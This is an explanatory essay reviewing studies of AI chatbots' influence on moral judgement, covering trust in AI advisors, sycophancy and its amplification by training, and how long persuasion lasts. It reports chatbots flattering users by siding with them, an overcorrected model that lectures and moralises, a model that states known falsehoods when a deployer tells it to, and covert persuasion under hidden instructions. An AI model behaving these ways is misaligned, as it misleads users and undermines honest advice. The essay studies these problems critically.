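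Wolff also found signs that content matters. In one of the dissertation's experiments, people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for either source. In another experiment, participants decided first and then saw advice. Many changed their decision when the advice opposed it, especially those who found the advice helpful. Wolff interprets all four studies as showing that people use advice to save effort. But people who choose between conflicting recommendations by their content are doing at least some evaluation. The link between changing a decision and finding the advice helpful is hard to interpret, because people who have just changed their minds have a motive to call the advice helpful.

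These results fit a mixture of deference and weighing reasons better than pure deference. People give some weight to the fact that an advisor took a side, and they probably give more when it offers a reason that is new to them. Landes and colleagues allow for such mixtures in their account of deference, but their third study could have detected the added effect of a new reason only if that effect was large.

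### How distrust and influence can coexist

People say they distrust moral advice from machines. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding people hiding in a cellar. They then saw advice from either a human expert or an AI system. Participants trusted the AI less even when it gave the same advice as the human expert, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame a person more for following it.

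Agreeing with the AI didn't remove the distrust. When participants agreed with a human advisor's advice, they tended to expect more agreement on other moral problems, but they were more inclined to regard good advice from an AI as a fluke. Participants also trusted utilitarian advisors, whether human or AI, less than advisors who said that killing is simply wrong, even after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. Since people expect AI to be utilitarian, they may distrust chatbots before hearing any advice from them.

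This doesn't contradict the evidence of influence, because Myers and Everett measured what people thought of the advisor. They asked for participants' own judgement only before the advice, so they couldn't tell whether the advice changed it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers both trust and influence, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI, but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on moral rules.

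People can reasonably be influenced by an advisor they trust less than another. Suppose someone is evenly split between two options and thinks an AI gives the right answer 60% of the time and a human expert 70%. If the AI recommends the first option, the person should become 60% confident in it, compared with 70% if the expert had recommended it. Trust ratings in these studies mostly show that AI comes second, but people may still find it worth listening to.

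That can't explain the second study by Landes and colleagues, in which people followed a chatbot they had just rated as terrible. The most likely explanation there is that people think about different things when asked about trust than when asked about laptops. When rating a chatbot's trustworthiness, they think about its record or about machines in general, but when deciding what to do about the uncle, they think about him, with a fluent paragraph in front of them. Most people also believe that advice hasn't affected them, so they may never see a need to discount it.

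Distrust may do little to limit the influence of a sensible-looking answer once a user has seen it, but it may still keep some people from asking. Experimenters don't measure that effect when they give everyone the advice, including people who would never have asked a chatbot about a promise. Landes and colleagues suspect that this aversion will make it hard for moral advisors to attract users. But people send hundreds of millions of messages a week about relationships and personal reflection, which suggests that the aversion doesn't deter them from raising personal matters with a general-purpose chatbot.

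## What happens when the chatbot sides with the person asking

Suppose the woman tells her parents about her brother's debts and he stops speaking to her. She asks a chatbot whether she was wrong, describing the risk to her parents at length and mentioning the promise once. If her brother asked the same chatbot, he would begin with the promise. A sycophantic chatbot would tell each that they had acted reasonably, and each would go into their next conversation more certain that the other should apologise.

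The trolley and laptop experiments assigned the direction of the advice at random, so it often contradicted what a person already thought. Sycophantic advice instead agrees with the user's existing view. It can make users more confident without changing anyone's position, so a poll that recorded only which side users were on would miss the effect.

If the woman was right to speak, a chatbot that tells her so is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. To apply that test to a quarrel, researchers need an independent view of who was wrong.

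### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly refine a chatbot with human ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so its replies get higher predicted scores. If raters pick agreeable replies slightly more often than their quality justifies, the reward model learns to score those replies too highly.

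A slight lean among raters can become a strong one in the chatbot. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement if replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices into scores, the difference in reward is

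ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(0.20/β), where a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested whether raters actually prefer agreeable replies. They graded how agreeable the replies were in three public datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote between two replies, voters preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

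Much of this preference was harmless because it concerned valid claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. That seems to describe the data correctly, but a small gap is not very reassuring if training can amplify it.

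Developers sometimes have a model grade replies against written criteria, and criteria that stress empathy or social harmony can also encourage flattery by rewarding agreement. When the Meta team trained a small Llama model on criteria chosen because they tended to reward agreement, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with criteria that played down the same values. In a test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about 7 points, so chatbots that remember their users may flatter them more.

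### How often models take the user's side

The most detailed study of flattery in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave eleven models three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. The second was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where strangers vote on who was in the wrong, all with verdicts against the poster. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as a plan to lie about having sent some documents.

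The researchers then took the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, and calculated the share that approved.

| Messages | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts judged against the poster | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | Not measured | 47% |

Their main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is a difference in percentage points, as the 48-point gap on requests for advice makes clear, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view, which would put the models' approval at only about 58%.

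These rates leave out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority for every model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the full counts for the requests for advice. Explicit approval ranged from 11% of all replies for one small Mistral model to 40% for DeepSeek, compared with 12% for people. Explicit disapproval ranged from 2% to 7% for the models, compared with 19% for people. The models therefore differ from people most consistently in how rarely they object. Cheng made much the same point to Stanford (2026): "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong".

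The Reddit result does not by itself show flattery. People score 0% only because the researchers selected posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and plenty of individual readers presumably disagreed with that comment. The models also had to choose between two labels, so a program that picked at random would have sided with the poster in 50% of cases, almost exactly the models' average. When the models could reply freely, 56% of their explicit judgements favoured the poster. Telling flattery from guesswork would also require the models' verdicts on posters whom the community had cleared. Other evidence does point to flattery, including the wide gap on requests for advice and the model described earlier that often sided with whoever was telling the story when given each side's account of a conflict in turn.

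A chatbot's approval is therefore weak evidence that a user acted well. For example, if a chatbot approves of 95% of users who acted well and 51% of those who acted badly, someone who is 50% sure of having acted well should be about 65% sure after hearing approval, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.51) ≈ 0.65. After hearing disapproval, they should be only about 9% sure, which is a good reason to reconsider.

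Approval rates for the statements about harmful acts ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. Many of the statements were single sentences cut from longer Reddit posts, so the models had no account of what had led up to the act. The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since released successors to most of the models.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison of chatbots with people in a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) dates the letter to 16 July and quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter too. A friend of the woman with the indebted brother might well take her side.

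Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. They had compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the conflict because people often treat chatbots as neutral outsiders, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They accept that friends and relatives might agree more or less often than strangers do. Strangers are a sensible comparison for someone who wants an outside opinion, but the results don't show that a chatbot flatters people more than their friends would.

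### Three experiments

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments in the United States to test how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four family or household conflicts, each based on a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong. In one conflict, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy although his sister-in-law has just had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had supposedly done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict.

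In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants in all three experiments rated how far they had been in the right, from 1 to 7. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. The table compares those who got agreement with those who got criticism.

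| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the average in the criticised group. In the live chat, for example, belief in being right averaged about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after agreement. The effects were smaller in the live chat than with imagined conflicts, perhaps because people knew their own quarrel well and had already made up their minds.

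The messages to the other person showed a similar pattern. About 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. However, the recipients were invented, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

Whether the reply was friendly or machine-like made no detectable difference to these judgements. Neither did disclosing that an AI had written it, although participants trusted the reply less and thought it worse when they believed it came from an AI. This fits the earlier finding that people can distrust a chatbot's advice and still follow it.

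The effects were larger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that flattery is more harmful when the adviser seems neutral. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, and some may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

People also rated replies that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, and they call on regulators to require tests for it before release.

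### What a neutral reply would have done

None of the three experiments included a group that received no advice or a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore measure the difference in effect between a chatbot that approves and one that condemns. If people in the live chat would have rated themselves at 5.2 without any advice, agreement had no effect on their judgement and criticism produced the whole difference.

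This matters most for the live chat, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The condemning chatbot was instructed to treat such behaviour as morally unacceptable whatever the user said, which makes it a poor model of sound advice. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance affects how people see their own quarrels, but not that the approving version distorted their judgement more than the condemning one did. The evidence for distortion is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where outside readers had found fault with the person.

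The approving chatbot was fairly realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both approved of the users' actions at rates much closer to the approving version's than to the condemning version's. So the comparison gives some idea of how people would react if their usual chatbots became much more critical.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes later studies, which Cheng and Lee also worked on, that included a neutral chatbot. The researchers generated its replies without instructions to take sides, then had a model remove any remaining praise or agreement. In one study, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than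 those who talked to the neutral one.

In a three-week study with 1,364 people, users of the agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. These results suggest that criticism accounts for much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. They don't settle this, because a person can be unwilling to apologise without blaming the other side more than before. If people take neutrality for approval, a neutral chatbot may also harden their views, and comparing the agreeing chatbot with it would then understate the harm.

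Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreement affected how people felt about the people in their lives. In another study, after one conversation with the agreeing chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18), and were more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Over the three weeks, its users rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. These differences are small, but if the woman feels there is nothing left to discuss with her brother, that could matter more than a slight change in who she thinks was right.

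People also tend to prefer an agreeing chatbot when they have a neutral alternative. Of 500 people who tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

Cheng and colleagues' main results rest on judgements and intentions that people reported soon after reading a reply or finishing a chat. Someone who feels unwilling to apologise then may still apologise the next day, after talking to a friend or calming down.

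### Sycophancy in real conversations

For its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade 37,657 conversations for sycophancy. The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

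Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations and about 7% of those on other topics. Relationships made up 12% of the sample (about 4,500 conversations) but a third of the sycophantic conversations (about 1,130 of 3,390). Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

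Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where users argued back and 9% of the others. Anthropic offers this as one reason for the high rate on relationships, where users pushed back in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But if pushback adds 9 percentage points to the rate wherever it occurs, 6 points more pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point (0.06 × 9). Most of the difference between 25% and 7% must have another cause. The one-sided account is an obvious candidate, since a question about a partner always leaves out the partner's version, while a question about a job offer may not involve another side.

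The 18% and 9% figures also don't measure the effect of pushback on Claude's answers, because users choose when to argue. They may argue more often in long or heated conversations, where Claude might have flattered them anyway. Experiments in which researchers apply the pressure themselves are better evidence that pressure alone can change a model's moral answers.

Anthropic's 9% isn't comparable with the 51% from Reddit, and it doesn't show that Claude rarely flatters people who are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected posters whom others had judged to be at fault, whereas most of Anthropic's users were asking about health, work or money and may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's grader was also a Claude model and was given the same one-sided stories, so it could detect an overconfident verdict but not whether the partner was really to blame. Staff checked a small subset of the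 grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

### Attempts to reduce it

Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers identified ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional conversations about relationships based on those patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

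To test the result, the researchers gave the new models real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new models continued these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with replies that appear to be its own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance, and it was also sycophantic less often in other areas of personal guidance.

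Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Much else changes between models, and the company had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the data for comparison. The choice of test conversations may also have favoured the newer model. Replies vary by chance, so including conversations in which Opus 4.6 had happened to flatter the user would make that model look worse than it usually is. The halved rate in this test also does not mean that the 25% found in ordinary relationship conversations has fallen to 12.5%.

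As a more general remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example with raters who lean 55% towards the agreeing reply, the penalty would be 0.20. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest correcting the ratings by recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting. For moral questions, both remedies require someone to decide when agreement is unwarranted. Letting users choose a chatbot's style seems less promising, given how many picked the agreeing one.

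A developer can also overcorrect. Meng warned in the letter to *Science* that less agreement could make chatbots seem less empathetic and put people off using them. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5, shows a hint of this. Anthropic reports that it is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Such a chatbot could lecture a woman about broken promises when she has just fallen out with her brother, which would help her no more than flattery.

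Progress on honesty has also been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a deployer's instructions to state things it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low. This is a different fault from siding with a user, but a business could exploit it to make its chatbot reassure every customer.

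## How long a change in moral judgement lasts

Most experiments described so far measured people's judgements within minutes of the advice. Two studies from April 2026 retested the same people two weeks later, and both report that much of the change remained. In both, however, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to push people in a particular direction. The results therefore show that deliberate attempts to change moral judgements can have effects that last two weeks, but they do not show how long the effect of ordinary advice lasts.

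### Twenty dilemmas, three times

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again straight afterwards. The discussions averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, everyone judged all 20 dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

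Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that scores people's leaning towards rules separately from their leaning towards consequences. A simple count of how many sacrifices people accept puts the two at opposite ends of one scale, so anyone who moved towards consequences would seem to have moved away from rules, even if they hadn't.

Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, illustrate the method with a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. Swerving would break a rule against harming people but have better consequences. In a matched version, a group of children stands where the old woman was, so swerving would both break the rule and have worse consequences. The full test has ten dilemmas in which rules and consequences conflict and ten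 in which they agree.

The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *U*. When they don't, they reject the harmful act with probability *D*, whatever its results. This gives two rejection rates:

rejection rate when rules and consequences agree = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

rejection rate when they conflict = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Researchers observe both rates, so they can work backwards to the two scores:

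*U* = rejection rate when they agree − rejection rate when they conflict

*D* = rejection rate when they conflict / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Ana and Ben each reject the harmful act in five of the ten conflict dilemmas. In the other ten, Ana rejects it nine times and Ben six times. Ana's *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her *D* is 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. Ben's *U* is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and his *D* is 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56. A simple count from the conflict dilemmas would score them the same, but Ana is more sensitive to both rules and consequences. Participants in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* accepted the harmful act in 48.8% of conflict dilemmas and 15.9% of the others, which gives a *U* of about 0.33 and a *D* of about 0.76.

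Ludwig and colleagues think *U* is a fairly good measure of concern for outcomes but find *D* harder to interpret. A high *D* can come from a principle against harming people or simply from a strong dislike of the idea.

### What remained after two weeks

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and had little effect on the other one:

| Chatbot | Leaning | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
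|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules (*D*) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Consequences (*U*) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | Rules (*D*) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based | Consequences (*U*) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The scores must have been standardised, because *D* could not otherwise be negative. They measure how much each person's judgement changed relative to other people's, but not how many verdicts changed.

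Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequence score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The average person who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had a higher rule score than about 82% of the other group at first, and about 70% two weeks later. Because the study was fairly small, the two-week difference in rule scores could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

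Lyu and colleagues suggest that consequence-based persuasion lasts longer than rule-based persuasion, but their results don't establish this. Between the last two tests, the rule score fell by 0.23, which was statistically significant, and the consequence score fell by 0.16, which was not. The difference between the two drops is far too small to rule out chance.

The main difficulty is that people discussed the same 20 dilemmas the researchers tested them on. Someone who spent several minutes deciding that a driver shouldn't swerve may remember that conclusion two weeks later and repeat it. Lyu and colleagues argue that two weeks is long enough to limit the role of memory and that people had internalised the arguments. Testing people on unfamiliar dilemmas would have been more convincing, because if the chatbot had changed how they weigh rules against consequences, the change should also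 appear in cases they had never discussed.

The first study also had no neutral group. Because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, the gap between the groups is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how either group would have scored two weeks later without any discussion.

### Policy views on the same day

The second study did have a neutral comparison group. Some of its 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, and the others judged them alone. Compared with those who judged alone, people who used the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules (*d* = 0.77) and lower on consequences (*d* = −0.75). People who used the consequence-based chatbot scored higher on consequences (*d* = 0.67) and about the same on rules. Each chatbot therefore had an immediate effect, but the second study had no follow-up, so neither study compares people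 with a neutral group after a delay.

Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination, the torture of terrorists, legal euthanasia and a ban on most private gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and lowered their agreement with ten of them. The significant reductions in agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no such effects for the consequence-based chatbot.

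These figures come from a mediation analysis and are not differences in support between the groups. The analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate change, in this case the rule score. The study assigned people to chatbots at random, but it did not randomize their rule scores. Religious people, for instance, might score high on rules and also oppose abortion and euthanasia for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

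It is also odd that a stronger attachment to moral rules should turn people against torture, vaccination and gun control alike. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people who want to avoid doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are, because supporting a new policy feels like an act they could be blamed for. That may be right, but habit could produce the same result. The rule-based answer is "no" to all 20 dilemmas in this test, while the consequence-based answer is "yes" to ten of them. People who had just been encouraged to say "no" 20 times may have kept saying it.

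### Five-minute conversations in Hong Kong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong each rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating for four of the acts, and chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, for the other four.

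The persuasive chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated the acts again. The table gives averages for the 26 whom the chatbot had pushed toward leniency on some acts and toward strictness on others.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
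| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The push towards strictness moved ratings by 1.25 points at first, and the push towards leniency moved them by about 0.4. The average did not cross the middle of the scale in either case. People still thought the acts they had judged harshly were quite immoral.

The effect sizes in the article make these changes look much larger. Teng and colleagues report *d* = 1.58 for strictness and 0.74 for leniency straight after the conversation, and 2.27 and 1.04 at the follow-up. The usual way to calculate *d* is to divide each change by the average spread of the ratings. This gives 0.95 for strictness and 0.45 for leniency straight after the conversation, and 0.95 and 0.53 at the follow-up, so the published figures must have been calculated with a smaller divisor. Even the usual calculation gives values that are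 too large here, because sorting acts by their starting rating reduces the spread at the start.

The ratings did not change significantly between the conversation and the follow-up, although Teng and colleagues also say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. By the usual calculation, the effect of the strict push didn't grow, because the spread of the ratings increased along with the average. The chatbot also had no consistent lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had changed their core moral values.

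### Regression to the mean

Unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by ratings closer to average, even if nothing happens in between. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose someone's settled view of the teacher with the ruler is about 5, but they answer 3 one day because they are distracted. Their next answer will probably be higher. If a chatbot argued for strictness in the meantime, it would seem to have persuaded them.

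Teng and colleagues' design is prone to this problem because the chatbot always pushed low starting ratings up and high ones down, which is where they would tend to drift anyway. Ratings for the neutral chats held steady at an average of about 5.4, but this is only weak evidence against drift. That average is close to the middle, so any drift from above and below would largely cancel out.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed how convincing such a false effect can be. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. For each face, a computer generated a "group rating" close to the student's own, which the student never saw. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, a standard analysis found that their ratings had moved towards the unseen group ratings, and put the probability of so strong a pattern arising by luck at less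 than one in a thousand. The effect vanished when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar starting ratings.

Moral judgements are unstable enough for this kind of drift to occur. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked 288 people to judge the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% moved to the opposite side of the scale. Few people said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and those who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again a week later.

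The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, so a rating should on average move about a third of the way back to the mean by the next test. Starting ratings in the Hong Kong study averaged about 6. Without any persuasion, acts that started at 7.5 would then be expected to fall by about 0.5 points, and acts that started at 3.2 to rise by about 1 point. After two weeks, the first group had actually fallen by 0.5 and the second had risen by 1.5. This comparison is rough because the correlation comes from different dilemmas and a different scale, but it suggests that regression to the mean could explain most or all of the lasting move towards leniency and much of the move towards strictness.

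In their supplement, Teng and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing the acts the chatbot argued about with acts from the neutral chats whose ratings had also started high or low. Ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation only for the acts the chatbot argued about. That is good evidence of an immediate effect, although people may have remembered their rating of an act they hadn't discussed and repeated it.

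The supplement's evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted, but the supplement's test would give the same result if the effect had disappeared. Suppose two sets of acts both start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers the ratings of one set to 7.0, where they stay, and the ratings of the other set drift down to 7.0 over the next two weeks. Both sets end at the same rating, so none of the chatbot's effect remains.

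The paper does not report the necessary test, which would compare the change from the first rating to the last for acts with similar starting ratings. For acts with low starting ratings, even the comparison between the conversation and the follow-up showed no significant difference.

Lyu and colleagues' result doesn't have this problem because they assigned their chatbots at random, regardless of participants' earlier views, so regression should have affected both groups equally. Their study is the stronger evidence that a change in moral judgement can last two weeks.

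Teng and colleagues also suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than human influence, citing a study in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. That study measured opinions of faces after people saw what a peer group had supposedly thought of each one, and the researchers corrected for regression to the mean. A five-minute argument about right and wrong differs from this in too many ways to infer much about AI from the comparison, and neither study compared a human and a chatbot on the same task.

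### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly gave some of them a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this only when the subject came up naturally, in a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation. The others used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

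The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. The covert effect did not appear to grow across the weekly surveys.

One reason for the weak effect is that the chatbot seldom made the argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did bring it up, it typically wrote 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even those who received the argument moved by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. People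 whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

The researchers measured the 21-point shift in the same survey, straight after the conversation, so it does not show how long persuasion lasts. They had planned to ask again four weeks later but dropped the second survey because the covert effect was so small.

A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform provides better evidence on duration. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. Attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were in place. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 for the next several weeks, and 0.03 after nine weeks, by which time it was no longer statistically significant.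 The researchers had not preregistered the pilot, and the topic was not really a moral dilemma. Still, the early decline is similar to the one in Lyu and colleagues' study, where between half and three quarters of the difference remained after two weeks. If moral changes kept fading in the same way, most of the effect would be gone within about two months, but nobody has followed people long enough to check.

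### From politics to morals

Covert political persuasion had a weak effect, but moral advice may have a stronger one. Velez and colleagues' chatbot could argue its case only when a conversation turned to jobs or money, and then only in a sentence or two. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to tell her parents about her brother's debts has chosen the subject and wants a full answer. In that respect, her conversation is much closer to the open one that moved opinion by 21 points.

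Unlike the chatbot in that conversation, an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to change her mind and will often agree with her. She also knows far more about her brother than most people know about basic income, which may make her view harder to change, although she wouldn't be asking if she were sure. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots instructed to argue against people's political views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while chatbots instructed to support their views did not make them more confident. If moral views work the same way, advice that contradicts her could affect her for longer than advice that agrees with her.

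The covert experiment is a better guide to the effect of unsolicited moral remarks. A chatbot helping a user word a message to her brother might add that honesty matters most in a family. One such comment probably has little effect. A chatbot that favoured honesty over loyalty in everything it wrote, from work emails to wedding speeches, would have far more chances to influence users than one that promotes a single policy. Velez and colleagues point out that a slant across many topics would also be easier for outside auditors to detect.

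Users may also notice covert persuasion. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Teng and colleagues did not directly ask their participants whether they realised that the chatbot was arguing for something. They concluded that participants were unaware of any influence because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but somebody can like a chatbot and still realise that it is arguing for something.

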